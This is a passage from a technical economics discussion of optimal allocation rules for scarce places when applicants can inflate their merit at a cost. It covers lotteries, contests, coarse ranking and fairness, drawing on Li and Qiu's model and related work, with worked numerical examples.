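Scarcity can still matter when a planner must choose between two rules, neither of which is optimal. In one of Chakravarty and Kaplan's examples, with one place and two applicants, a contest leaves a net surplus of 0.145 and a lottery leaves 0.137. With a third applicant, the contest's surplus falls to 0.134, below the lottery's. If there is also a second place, the contest is ahead again, at 0.30 against 0.27. In all three cases, the optimal rule is a capped contest that pools the same applicants.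 Earlier studies found that scarcity favours lotteries over queues, and Chakravarty and Kaplan reconcile this with their own result by pointing out that those studies compared only these two rules.

### How costly misreporting differs

Hartline and Roughgarden's money-burning model and Li and Qiu's model both involve wasted effort, but their assumptions are nearly reversed. In Hartline and Roughgarden's model, a given effort costs every applicant the same, applicants differ in how much they want the place, and the planner judges a match by how much the applicant values the place. In Li and Qiu's model, applicants all want the place equally but differ in what a given signal costs them, and the planner judges a match by merit, a standard the applicants need not share.

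In Li and Qiu's model, the planner can therefore learn something about applicants without anyone inflating their merit, by letting the odds of a place rise gently enough with merit. With money burning, keener applicants can get better odds only by exerting effort, since otherwise everyone would claim to be keen. That is why a pure lottery is often optimal there, even though the planner wants places to go to the people who want them most. In Li and Qiu's model, the ranges of merit over which the planner randomises also depend on the number of places.

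Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, studies an intermediate case. His planner cares about a trait such as medical need, but can learn only what applicants are willing to pay, in money that is not wasted. If people with more of the trait tend to be willing to pay more, selling the places works, even for a planner with no interest in revenue. If they tend to be willing to pay less, the planner does best to ignore willingness to pay and allocate by visible characteristics, with a lottery among people who share them. His example is a flu vaccine, which does the most good when it goes to people who meet many others at work, and they may well be poorer than average. The planner also has to ban resale, or the places will end up with the highest payers.

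### Whether the welfare of cheats should count

Under the utilitarian objective, a place obtained with a false claim counts as much as one obtained honestly, and the effort of lying counts as a loss to society. Some people will object that applicants who lie forfeit the right to have their welfare counted. If the planner accepts this objection, the effect on the rule depends on whether she ignores the liars' benefit from a place, their effort, or both.

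If the planner disregards only the cost of inflating, on the grounds that applicants bring it on themselves, utilities add up to k under any rule that fills the places. The welfare term is then the same for all these rules, so strict ranking is best for any α above 0. If the planner instead disregards the whole welfare of anyone who inflates, including the benefit of the place, the case for a lottery becomes stronger. In the cutoff example, every winner except one of merit 1 inflates, so the strict rule produces no welfare that counts, while a lottery under which everyone reports honestly produces the full 0.5 per applicant.

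Neither version fits the cutoff example well, because the people who inflate there are the ones the planner wants to select. They exaggerate because they cannot honestly reach the bar the planner has set, and the planner is not deceived. Forfeiture fits the Danish and German cases better, where students and patients lost their places to others who had lied or whose doctors had lied. With equal weights, such a displacement counts as a gain of 1 for one person and a loss of 1 for another, so only the effort of lying counts as harm. A planner who thinks the displaced applicant's loss matters more would have to add that to the objective.

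### Whether the fairness argument is the same

Li and Qiu call their utilitarian aim fair partly because, before anyone's merit is known, everyone has the same chance of being in any position. The best-known fairness argument for lotteries, from the philosopher John Broome's 1990 paper *Fairness*, starts instead from claims, which are reasons, owed to a person, to give that person a good. Broome thinks fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, the only way to satisfy them equally is to give it to nobody. A lottery gives each person an equal chance, which partly substitutes for the good itself, and the good still goes to someone.

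The fairness argument for lotteries does not depend on applicants' ability to cheat. If officials could see everybody's merit perfectly, nobody would waste effort and the welfare argument for lotteries would no longer apply, but two applicants with exactly equal claims would still be owed an equal chance. The welfare argument also does not require equal chances. Hartline and Roughgarden note that when the hazard rate rises, any rule that ignores the applicants' bids and fills the places is optimal, including one that always gives the place to the first person on the list. Under Broome's account, always choosing the first person is unfair to the others.

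The two arguments are closest when applicants near a cutoff have almost the same merit. It would be strange if fairness required a lottery between equal claims but gave a slightly weaker claim no chance, so Broome's reasoning also supports some randomising between nearly equal claims. However, the two arguments can support lotteries of different widths. If inflating a signal becomes easier, the planner has to flatten the odds over a wider range of merit to keep applicants honest, even though their claims are no closer than before. Fairness to the applicants then doesn't justify the wider lottery, and those with stronger claims could reasonably complain.

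People also judge fairness by the outcome. Chakravarty and Kaplan observe that losers have more reason to envy the winners in a lottery than in a contest, because contest winners have given up more for their success, even though losers are worse off in a contest. In 2007 the manager of a popular block of flats in Exeter said that first come, first served was the fairest way to sell them, and the education director in Brighton said that a lottery was the fairest way to allocate school places.

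## Incentive compatibility when a false report costs effort

In Li and Qiu's model, the planner decides how an applicant's chance of a place, Q(θ), rises with merit. Applicants then choose how much to inflate their signals, and this determines their utility, U(θ). The planner cannot set the two curves separately, because any applicant can imitate a stronger one by making the effort to send a higher signal. Li and Qiu work out which pairs of curves are possible.

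### Three conditions on chances and utilities

Suppose that Q never falls as merit rises, and that there are enough places to provide those chances. Some rule then produces Q and U together if and only if, at every level of merit,

1. the slope of U lies between 0 and η,
2. U(θ) is at most Q(θ), and
3. the slope of U is exactly η wherever U(θ) is below Q(θ).

The slope limits come from comparing two applicants, one of merit 0.4 and one of merit 0.5. We can assume the stronger one sends a signal of at least 0.5, because the planner can always ask for a signal no lower than true merit, which costs the applicant nothing and makes imitation harder. The weaker applicant could send the same signal by inflating 0.1 more, at an extra cost of 0.1η, and would have the same chance of a place. U(0.4) must therefore be at least U(0.5) − 0.1η, or the weaker applicant would imitate the stronger one. The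 stronger applicant can send whatever the weaker one sends at no greater cost, so utility never falls as merit rises.

U cannot exceed Q because the cost of inflation is never negative.

The gap between Q and U is the cost of inflation, so an applicant whose U is below Q sends a signal above true merit. Suppose an applicant of merit 0.4 sends 0.45. An applicant of merit 0.42 can send the same signal with 0.02 less inflation, and so gets at least 0.02η more utility. The slope of U is therefore at least η, and since it cannot be steeper, it is exactly η. If the applicant of merit 0.4 reports honestly, the stronger applicant saves nothing by copying the report, because neither makes any effort, so U can be flatter where nobody inflates.

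The conditions are also sufficient. Given a pair of curves that satisfies them, the planner can ask an applicant of merit θ for the signal

s(θ) = θ + (Q(θ) − U(θ)) / η

which costs exactly the gap between Q and U. Nobody gains by imitating a stronger applicant, because U rises no faster than η. Imitating a weaker applicant who reports honestly yields that applicant's utility, which is no higher than one's own. Imitating a weaker applicant who inflates saves η for each unit of difference in merit, at most. If everyone between the two also inflates, U has already risen by that amount. If someone between them reports honestly, that person's utility equals a chance at least as good as the one the imitator would get, and the imitator's own utility is at least as high.

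### From chances to utilities

Once the planner has fixed Q and the utility of the least deserving applicant, only one curve U satisfies the conditions. If the least deserving applicant does not inflate, it is

U(θ) = the lowest value of Q(θ′) + η(θ − θ′) over all θ′ ≤ θ

An applicant of merit θ′ has utility of at most Q(θ′), and utility can rise by at most η per unit of merit. So for each weaker applicant θ′, U(θ) is at most Q(θ′) + η(θ − θ′), and U(θ) equals the lowest of these bounds. Starting from the lowest merit, U equals Q as long as the slope of Q is at most η. Where Q becomes steeper, U rises in a straight line with slope η until it meets Q again.

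In the cutoff example, Q jumps from 0 to 1 at merit 0.5. With η at 2, U reaches 1 only at merit 1. If η were 4, U would reach 1 at merit 0.75, and everyone above that point would report honestly.

### Two applicants when the highest merit wins

Li and Qiu illustrate their results with two applicants, one place and η equal to 1. Merit lies between 0 and 1, and the probability that an applicant's merit is at most θ is F(θ) = θ², so three quarters of applicants are above 1/2. If the place goes to the applicant of higher merit, an applicant wins whenever the rival's merit is lower, which gives Q(θ) = θ². The slope of this curve is 2θ, which passes 1 at merit 1/2. Hence

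U(θ) = θ² up to merit 1/2, and U(θ) = θ − 1/4 above it

For θ above 1/2, the gap between Q and U is (θ − 1/2)². When η = 1, this gap is both the amount of inflation and its cost.

| Merit | Chance of the place | Signal sent | Cost of inflation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.8125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
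| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If everyone reported honestly, a signal s would win with probability s². Applicants would then inflate signals above 1/2, because a slightly higher signal would add more to the chance of winning than it cost. They stop inflating when a signal s in this range wins with probability s − 1/4, because an extra unit of signal then adds exactly what it costs. An applicant of merit 0.6 who reports honestly wins with probability 0.35 and bears no cost, for a net payoff of 0.35. Inflating gives the same payoff, since a signal of 0.61 wins with probability 0.36 and costs 0.01, and a signal of 1.25 wins for certain and costs 0.65.

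Averaged over the distribution of merit, each applicant wastes effort worth 7/96 of the value of the place, so the two together waste 7/48, or about 0.146. Unlike in the cutoff example, the most deserving applicants put the most effort into inflating their reports. The chance of winning the place rises most steeply near the top, where a small lead in merit decides many contests, so applicants there inflate to protect that lead. If the planner gives the applicants' welfare some weight, the best rule in this example randomises over a middle range of merit.

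### The difference from rules with payments

When a planner can charge money, fixing everyone's chances of getting a place also fixes their utilities up to a constant, as in the money-burning model. The constant is the same for everyone, so charging everyone 0.1 more lowers each person's utility by 0.1. The lecture notes *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* give the matching formula for payments, due to Roger Myerson, and a remark in *Myerson's Payment Characterization* extends it to chances averaged over the rivals.

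With costly misreporting, a loss imposed on the lowest-merit applicant shrinks as merit rises and eventually disappears. Suppose two applicants compete for one place, with merits uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and η equal to 1. After they send their signals, the planner tosses a coin to decide whether the higher signal wins or the two draw lots, so an applicant of merit θ wins with probability Q(θ) = 1/4 + θ/2. The slope of Q is 1/2, which is less than η, so everyone can report honestly and U equals Q. Now suppose the planner refuses signals below 1/4 but keeps everyone's chances the same. An applicant of merit 0 needs effort worth 1/4 to reach the minimum, so U(0) falls from 1/4 to 0. U then rises at slope 1 and meets Q at merit 1/2. The applicant of merit 0 loses 1/4, one of merit 1/4 loses 1/8, and everyone above 1/2 loses nothing. With payments, all of them would have lost 1/4.

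Applicants between 1/4 and 1/2 already meet the minimum, but they are still worse off because they have to inflate their reports to stay ahead of the weaker applicants who have moved up to it. Effort by applicants at the bottom can only lower the utilities of those above them, so under the best rule the least deserving applicant never inflates.

The problem is also harder to solve without payments. In the money-burning model, the planner could rank applicants by the ratio (1 − F)/f because each part of the curve Q contributed separately to total utility. Here U depends on the lowest of many ceilings. Raising Q at one level of merit may leave everyone else's utility unchanged or lift the whole straight line above that point, so Li and Qiu cannot reduce the problem to such a ranking.

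### Why averaging two workable rules can fail

The pairs of curves that satisfy the three conditions do not form a convex set, meaning that the average of two such pairs can violate the conditions. To see this, take the two applicants with F(θ) = θ² again and compare the rule under which the applicant with the highest merit wins with a pure lottery, where Q and U are 1/2 for everyone.

Averaging the two pairs gives an applicant of merit 1 a chance of 0.75 and a utility of 0.625. An applicant of merit 0.9 would have a chance of 0.655 and a utility of 0.575, and so would spend 0.08 in effort on a signal of 0.98. The applicant of merit 1 could send 0.98 without effort and get a utility of 0.655, which is more than 0.625, so no rule can produce the averaged pair. Above merit 1/2, the averaged U lies below the averaged Q, yet the slope of U is only 1/2, the average of 1 and 0.

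The planner can still offer the averaged chances, and applicants then get more than the averaged utilities. If the planner collects the signals first and then tosses a coin to choose between the two rules, an applicant of merit θ has a chance of θ²/2 + 1/4. Its slope is θ, which is at most 1, so nobody inflates. If the planner tosses the coin in public before applicants choose their signals, they inflate whenever it selects the contest, and on average they waste about 0.073. The place goes to the same person in both cases.

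Mechanism designers often search only the extreme points of a convex set, because a linear objective reaches its maximum at one of them. That method is not available here, so Li and Qiu first drop the requirement that U climb at slope η wherever it is below Q. The two remaining conditions, that U never exceeds Q and never climbs faster than η, survive averaging. If all applicants' merits come from the same distribution, the planner can therefore take an optimal rule for this easier problem, swap the applicants' roles and average the results to get an equally good rule that treats everyone alike. The planner also wants U to be as high as these conditions allow, so U climbs at slope η wherever it is below Q. The solution thus meets the dropped requirement and solves the original problem, and the planner only has to find one pair of curves for everyone.

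### When lies are either free or impossible

The standard models of evidence, in which every lie is either free or impossible, avoid these difficulties. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, let the messages a person can send depend on that person's true characteristics, and ask when the revelation principle still holds. Under this principle, anything a planner can achieve with some rule, the planner can also achieve with a rule under which everyone tells the truth. Perez-Richet and Skreta explain that conditions like Green and Laffont's ensure that the principle holds by requiring that if A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C.

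Imitation does not carry over in this way when lying takes moderate effort. In the cutoff example, where nobody inflates by more than 0.5, an applicant of merit 0.2 could pass as 0.6, and one of merit 0.6 could pass as 1, but the applicant of merit 0.2 could not pass as 1. The planner can therefore tell the two apart by asking the applicant of merit 0.6 for a signal of 1, though that applicant must then inflate.

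*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example with the same structure. A seller has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and a sale is worth 20 to her. Using dyes or scents, she can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, and rotten produce look fresh for 30. The buyer wants any crate that isn't rotten. If he accepts crates that look decent, the seller of a rotten crate will spend 10 to gain 20. If he accepts only crates that look fresh, he gets all the fresh and decent crates and no rotten ones, because the seller of a decent crate will pay 10 to make it look fresh but the seller of a rotten one will not pay 30. No rule under which the seller is always honest achieves this.

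When every lie is either effortless or impossible, nobody spends effort on lying, and U always equals Q. Such models can show which rules applicants would defeat by lying, but they leave out the wasted effort that the welfare argument for lotteries depends on.

### Whether to tell applicants where they stand

So far, the signal the planner asks each applicant for has depended only on that applicant's own merit. A planner could instead collect everyone's claims first, then use them all to tell each applicant what signal to send. Li and Qiu call this coordination. The earlier example with quadratic costs showed that it can leave the stronger applicant worse off.

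The loss can be much larger when costs are linear. In an earlier draft of their companion paper, Li and Qiu consider two applicants whose merits are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, with η equal to 1. If the highest signal wins, Q(θ) = θ, which is no steeper than η, so everyone reports honestly and nothing is wasted. In the coordinated scheme, the planner asks only the applicant with the higher claim for evidence. That applicant learns from the request that they are ahead, which Li and Qiu call information leakage, and is willing to spend up to the full value of the place to produce the evidence and win. The planner therefore has to ask for a signal equal to 1 plus the loser's merit, and the winner spends two thirds of the value of the place on average.

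In the current version, Li and Qiu prove a general result for rules under which the chance of a place never falls with merit. For any such rule that uses coordination, there is one without it that gives every applicant the same chance and at least as much utility. They assume that

- utility changes continuously with the signal, rises with the chance of a place, and never rises with the signal or falls with merit;
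- if a weaker applicant finds a higher signal worth sending for a better chance, a stronger applicant does too; and
- stronger applicants have higher certainty equivalents, where an applicant's certainty equivalent is the fixed signal that would be exactly as burdensome as a random one.

The result depends on each applicant's certainty equivalent, the fixed signal that takes as much inflation as a random one does on average. Suppose a coordinated scheme asks an applicant of merit 0.5 for a signal of either 0 or 1, with equal odds, depending on the rival's claim. This applicant inflates by 0.25 on average, the same as for a fixed signal of 0.75. An applicant of merit 0 who imitates the stronger one inflates by 0.5 on average, the same as for a fixed signal of 0.5. The planner can therefore replace the random request with a fixed signal of 0.5, which takes the imitator as much inflation as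 before and the stronger applicant none. Whenever the planner asks for 0 instead, this advantage is lost, because both applicants can send that signal without inflating.

Linear and quadratic costs of inflation both satisfy the condition on certainty equivalents. When effort costs everyone the same, as in the money-burning model, the certainty equivalents are equal and coordination makes no difference. That is why it did not matter in that model whether only the winner or both applicants made the effort. Li and Qiu show that if certainty equivalents strictly fall with merit, some scheme with random requests does better than a scheme without coordination, but they do not identify the best one. The theorem does not cover the fixed cost of registering a false address, because even the smallest lie causes a sudden drop in utility.

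The same reasoning applies to other information. If the number of places or applicants is uncertain, Li and Qiu's earlier draft implies that the planner should reveal nothing about it before applicants choose their signals. Shortlisting also reveals information, since researchers invited to write a full proposal know that their odds have improved. This may help explain why two-stage applications at the American National Science Foundation seemed to save little work. But the theorem counts only applicants' effort, and shortlisting can also save reviewers' time.

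### Contests with bands

Without coordination, each applicant chooses a signal and bears its cost whether or not they get a place, so the rule is a contest. Li and Qiu show that when all applicants face the same costs and the same distribution of merit, the planner needs only coarse-ranking contests. In these contests, the planner sets bands of signals and gives everyone within a band the same rank, while signals outside the bands keep their strict order. The k places go to the applicants with the highest ranks, and those who tie for the last places draw lots.

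If r rivals rank above an applicant, and z applicants, including this one, share the same rank, the chance of a place is

- 1 if r + z is at most k,
- (k − r)/z if k lies between r and r + z, and
- 0 if r is at least k.

For example, if there are two places and four applicants tie behind one rival, each of the four has a 1/4 chance of a place. A winner-takes-all contest has no bands, and a pure lottery has one band that covers everybody. Chakravarty and Kaplan's capped contest has a single band at the top.

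A planner may have to choose at random among several coarse-ranking contests, because in a single contest the chance of a place jumps at the edge of each band, and applicants just below an edge will inflate their signals to get over it. If the contests have different edges and the planner draws one after applicants have sent their signals, the chances rise more gradually and fewer applicants have a reason to inflate. The simplest case is the weighted lottery in the first two-applicant example, where the higher signal won with probability 3/4. It is an even mixture of a winner-takes-all contest and a pure lottery.

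## The optimal rule for a fixed number of applicants

Strict ranking leads to waste only where the chance of a place rises by more than η for each extra unit of merit, so the planner has to decide how to allocate places in those ranges. Li and Qiu prove that for any α strictly between 0 and 1, the best rule divides the range of merit into three kinds of interval.

| Interval | Chance of a place | Slope of utility | Inflation |
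|---|---|---|---|
| No-tension | as under strict ranking | below η | none |
| No-effort | a straight line with slope η | η | none |
| Efficient | as under strict ranking | η | some |

In a no-tension interval, the odds of getting a place under strict ranking rise so slowly with merit that a false claim is not worth its cost. In an efficient interval, the planner keeps strict ranking even though applicants inflate their claims to hold their positions. In a no-effort interval, the planner replaces the curve Q_E with a straight line just flat enough to make inflating claims pointless, which requires a lottery. A rule can contain several intervals of each kind, and their order depends on the distribution of merit and the number of places.

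### How many places a group can receive

The planner cannot raise everyone's chances at once, because there are only k places. In the earlier example, two applicants compete for one place and F(θ) = θ². At least one of them has merit above 1/2 with probability 1 − (1/4)² = 15/16, so an applicant above 1/2 can win the place at most 15/16 of the time. Strict ranking reaches this limit because it never chooses someone below 1/2 over someone above.

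The same reasoning applies at every level of merit and for any number of places. Applicants above a given merit can never expect more places between them than strict ranking would give them:

∫ Q(t) f(t) dt ≤ ∫ Q_E(t) f(t) dt, with both integrals running from θ to the highest merit, for every θ

Q_E(θ) is the probability that fewer than k of the n − 1 rivals have higher merit.

These limits are necessary. Border's theorem, a result from auction theory described in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), shows that they are also sufficient, so any curve Q that rises with merit and respects them can be produced by some way of handing out the places.

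*Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (2025) explains that when the limit holds with equality at some level of merit, the place goes to an applicant above that level whenever there is one. Under Li and Qiu's optimal rule, the limit holds with equality at both ends of every no-effort interval, so applicants above the interval always rank ahead of those inside it, who always rank ahead of those below it. Chance matters only between applicants in the same interval, and the interval as a whole receives as many places as it would under strict ranking.

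### Why the planner never settles for a little less inflation

Li and Qiu show that it is never optimal for a planner to add only enough randomness to reduce inflation without eliminating it.

Suppose that applicants inflate over some range of merit, so that their utility is below their chance of a place. Their utility then depends on how tempting it is for weaker applicants to imitate them, and a small change in their own chances doesn't affect it. The planner can therefore move a little of the chance of a place from a less deserving applicant in this range to a more deserving one without changing anyone's utility. Total effort, which is total chances minus total utility, also stays the same, but the winners' merit rises. The best rule therefore makes all such changes up to the feasibility limit, which means ranking applicants strictly wherever they inflate.

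So nobody inflates where the ranking is not strict. There, the chance of a place must rise with slope η, the steepest slope that gives nobody a reason to inflate. If the slope were lower, the planner could increase it slightly, giving stronger applicants a better chance and weaker ones a worse chance, and still give nobody a reason to inflate. That would raise the winners' merit without lowering utility.

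Li and Qiu's formal proof uses optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path instead of a single number. They go through the levels of merit in order, choose the slope of U at each one, and keep track of how many places go to applicants above it. Each constraint has a shadow price, which is the amount the planner would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. Let γ(θ) be the price of the requirement that U cannot exceed Q, and λ(θ) the price of the feasibility limit. At the optimum,

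γ′(θ) = λ(θ) − α

Where the feasibility limit does not bind, λ is 0 and the planner can move chances freely between neighbouring applicants. A slightly higher chance for an applicant of merit θ is worth αθ in matching efficiency plus γ(θ) in utility. This sum must be the same for all applicants in such a region, so γ falls at the constant rate α. It can therefore be 0 at only one point, and wherever it is positive, U equals Q and nobody inflates. A similar equation for the slope of U shows that the slope must be 0 or η, and a separate argument rules out 0.

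### Solving the example with two applicants

With F(θ) = θ² and η = 1, strict ranking gives Q_E(θ) = θ², whose slope exceeds 1 above merit 1/2. In this example, the three kinds of interval appear at most once each, in a fixed order: no-tension up to a merit a, no-effort from a to b, and efficient above b. Li and Qiu prove that this order holds whenever Q_E is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as merit rises.

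Between a and b, the chance of a place is the straight line a² + (θ − a). Since a lies below 1/2, where Q_E is still flatter than the line, applicants in the lower part of the interval get better chances than under strict ranking. Those near the top get worse ones. The gains and losses have to balance, because the interval must receive as many places as before, and this determines b once the planner has chosen a:

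3(a + b)² = 4b + 2a

To choose a, the planner compares the gain and the loss from starting the interval slightly lower. Lowering a raises the line by the same small amount at every merit above a. The line still gives utility above b, though it no longer gives the chance of a place there, so everyone above a gains. They make up a share 1 − a² of all applicants.

The extra chances for applicants in the interval have to come from somewhere, and they come from applicants at its upper end, of merit b. The loss of merit is therefore the share of applicants in the interval, b² − a², multiplied by the gap between b and the average merit in the interval. This product simplifies to (b − a)²(b + 2a)/3. At the optimum, the weighted gain and loss are equal:

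α(b − a)²(b + 2a)/3 = (1 − α)(1 − a²)

When α is about 0.765, the interval runs from a = (√7 − 2)/3, or about 0.215, to b = 1, the highest merit, so nobody inflates. The same rule is best for any lower α above 0. The applicants' utilities already sum to their maximum of 1, so a planner who cares more about the applicants has nothing to gain by changing it. As α rises above 0.765, the interval shrinks from both ends.

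| Weight on matching α | No-effort interval | Matching efficiency | Summed utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.765 | 0.215 to 1 | 0.775 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.248 to 0.947 | 0.785 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 0.342 to 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.896 |
| 1 | none | 0.800 | 0.854 |

A pure lottery also gives summed utilities of 1, but its matching efficiency is only 0.667. Compared with strict ranking, the best rule without inflation eliminates all the wasted effort, which is 0.146 of the value of the place, and lowers matching efficiency by only 0.025, about 3 percent.

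Suppose the planner compromises by giving the place to the higher signal with probability 0.8 and otherwise drawing lots, without saying in advance which it will be. An applicant of merit θ then has a 0.8θ² + 0.1 chance of a place. The slope of this chance exceeds 1 above merit 0.625, so the strongest applicants still inflate. Matching efficiency is 0.773 and summed utilities are 0.949. Both are lower than under the rule that eliminates inflation, because the compromise draws lots between very unequal applicants as often as between similar ones.

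In this example, even a planner who cares almost entirely about merit should randomise a little. A narrow no-effort interval of width d raises summed utilities by about d²/6 and lowers matching efficiency by about d⁴/18. Halving the width cuts the gain to a quarter but the loss to a sixteenth, so for any α below 1, a narrow enough interval improves the planner's objective.

### When the planner accepts inflation

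At α = 0.9, the 38 percent of applicants with merit above 0.789 inflate their signals. An applicant just below this threshold reports honestly and has a 0.564 chance of getting a place. One just above it sends a signal of 0.848 and has a 0.623 chance, and the increase exactly offsets the cost of inflating. Nobody sends a signal between 0.789 and 0.848, and the planner can treat any such signal as 0.789.

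The strongest applicants inflate slightly less than under strict ranking. An applicant of merit 1 sends a signal of 1.225 instead of 1.25, because applicants just below the efficient interval no longer inflate to keep up, so those inside it can inflate less and still stay ahead.

Li and Qiu write in their introduction that it may be best to keep strict ranking and accept the effort if the weight on applicants' utilities is high enough. Their formulas imply the reverse. In the example, an efficient interval exists only when α is above 0.765, which leaves a weight of less than 0.235 on utilities. As α approaches 0, the merit gained by strict ranking counts for almost nothing in the objective, while wasted effort counts almost in full. The sentence in the introduction is probably a slip, since Li and Qiu's earlier draft says only that the choice depends on the planner's weights.

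### What the lottery looks like for two actual applicants

The curve Q determines only average chances, so the planner also needs a procedure for each pair of signals. Usually several procedures give the same averages. One that works for α up to 0.765 combines a contest with a random cap.

After collecting the signals, the planner tosses a coin. On heads, the higher signal wins. On tails, the planner draws a cap between 0.215 and 1 and treats all signals above the cap as equal. If both applicants are above the cap, a second coin toss decides between them, and otherwise the higher signal wins. The cap has to follow a particular distribution for the average chances to come out right. For any merit m between 0.215 and 1, the probability that the planner uses no cap or draws one above m must be

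2(m + 2) / (3(1 + m)²)

This falls from 1 at merit 0.215 to 1/2 at merit 1. Under each possible cap, the contest has a single band at the top, so the procedure amounts to choosing a coarse-ranking contest at random.

Under this procedure, the stronger applicant's chance of winning depends only on the merit of the weaker one.

| Merit of the weaker applicant | Chance that the stronger one wins |
|---|---|
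| below 0.215 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 |

The stronger applicant always has at least a 3/4 chance of winning, and the weaker one wins in about 13 percent of all pairs, so the rule is much closer to a contest than to a pure lottery. The weaker applicant's chances are best when both have high merit, and then the two can't differ by much in merit.

The planner can also run such a rule with dice. Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Alea Iacta Est*, prove that when there are finitely many levels of merit, the planner can achieve any feasible set of average chances by assigning a die to each level, rolling for every applicant and giving the places to the highest rolls. When there is one place and merit has the same distribution for everyone, an algorithm can construct the dice efficiently, and the planner can use the same set for all applicants. A grant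 agency could run such a lottery by adding to each proposal's score a random number whose spread depends on the score.

If average chances rise with merit, the planner can also choose a procedure in which a higher signal never hurts an applicant against any particular rival. *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* (2011) credits this result to Manelli and Vincent. The result matters for a public body that has to defend individual decisions, because an applicant could reasonably complain if a better score sometimes counted against them, even under a procedure that was fair on average.

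Applicants in the no-effort interval have no strict incentive to be honest. If an applicant of merit 0.5 sends a signal of 0.6, the chance of a place rises by 0.1, but the inflation also costs 0.1. Li and Qiu make the usual assumption that indifferent applicants follow the planner's recommendation. A planner who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can make honesty strictly better, for example by drawing lots among all applicants one time in a hundred, which lowers matching efficiency by only about 0.001.

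### Who gains and who loses

Compared with strict ranking, the rule for α up to 0.765 leaves no applicant worse off in the example.

| Merit | Chance under strict ranking | Utility under strict ranking | Chance and utility under the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
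| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Applicants with merit between 0.215 and 0.785 have a better chance of a place. Those above 0.785 have a worse chance, but the effort they save is worth more than the chance they lose. Everyone with merit above 1/2 gains the same amount, 0.081. An applicant of merit 1 is no longer certain of a place but avoids effort worth a quarter of the place's value.

These gains are averages over possible rivals. A strong applicant who loses a coin toss to a weaker one would have won the place under strict ranking, and the saved effort may not make up for losing it.

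Weak applicants would still prefer a pure lottery, which gives everyone a chance of 0.5. The optimal rule gives a lower chance to applicants with merit below 0.669, who make up 45 percent of the pool.

### Why the distortion falls in the middle

When α is above 0.765, the planner departs from strict ranking only for applicants in the middle of the range. Li and Qiu contrast this with standard auction theory, where a revenue-maximising seller typically distorts the allocation for the bidders who value the item least.

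The difference arises because the two settings tempt people to lie in opposite directions. In an auction, a keen bidder may pretend to be less keen in order to pay less. The seller can discourage this by making it unattractive to look like a weak bidder, for example by setting a reserve price below which nobody can win. The item then sometimes goes unsold, and low-value bidders lose out. Where applicants inflate their merit, as Li and Qiu note in their companion paper, a weak applicant is tempted to pretend to be strong. The planner can discourage this by improving the odds of weak applicants who report honestly, so that they gain less from lying.

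Applicants above the no-effort interval also benefit, because they need less effort to stay ahead. The gain in the optimality condition therefore depends on 1 − a², the share of applicants above the bottom of the interval. Flattening the odds only at the very top would help few people. At the very bottom, nobody was inflating anyway, because the odds rise too slowly there to make it worthwhile.

The location of the distortion is specific to this example, however. For α below 0.765, the no-effort interval extends to the highest merit, so the planner randomises among the strongest applicants too. With a different number of places, the interval can also start at the lowest merit.

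Suppose three applicants compete for two places, with merit spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η = 1. Under strict ranking, an applicant loses only if both rivals are stronger, so Q_E(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ)². The curve is steepest at merit 0, where applicants compete mostly to avoid coming last. In total, applicants waste effort worth half a place under strict ranking, a quarter of the value of the two places.

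For α up to about 0.727, the best rule has a no-effort interval from merit 0 to 3/4, followed by a no-tension interval. An applicant of merit 0 gets a place 3/16 of the time, compared with never under strict ranking. Nobody inflates their merit, and matching efficiency falls only from 1.25 to about 1.22, whereas a pure lottery would lower it to 1.

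## Why randomising still pays when the pool is large

Most schemes have hundreds or thousands of applicants, and a large pool makes strict ranking more wasteful. Smaller versions of the cutoff example show why, with places for half the applicants and η equal to 2. With six applicants for three places, an applicant's chance under strict ranking rises by at most 1.875 per unit of merit. That is less than the cost of a unit of inflation, so everyone reports honestly. The chance rises gradually because, in so small a pool, it depends heavily on which rivals happen to apply. With eight applicants for four places, the steepest rise is 2.19, and with 100 applicants for 50 places it is about 8. As the pool grows, the luck of who applies averages out, and the chance approaches a sudden jump from 0 to 1 at the cutoff.

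Li and Qiu work out the best rule for large pools in two cases. In one, the number of places grows in proportion to the number of applicants, as in university admission or public housing. In the other, all the applicants compete for a single place, as with a prestigious fellowship.

### Places for a fixed share of the applicants

Suppose the numbers of applicants and places grow in proportion. Li and Qiu prove that for any α strictly between 0 and 1, once the pool is large enough, the best rule has a no-effort interval that spans the cutoff, within which the planner randomises. Just above this interval there may be an efficient interval, and applicants further from the cutoff are in no-tension intervals.

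When merit is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the pool is very large, the band has a simple formula. Let c be the cutoff and d the width of the band. The chance of a place is 0 at the bottom of the band and rises by η per unit of merit, so it reaches ηd at the top. The band therefore uses up places for a share ηd²/2 of all applicants. Under strict ranking, those places would have gone to everyone between c and the top of the band, so the band must run

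from c − d + ηd²/2 to c + ηd²/2

A wider band is better for the applicants. Under strict ranking, utility rises from the cutoff with slope η until it reaches 1. With the band, it starts to rise at the bottom of the band. The whole curve shifts left by d − ηd²/2, and average utility per applicant rises by the same amount.

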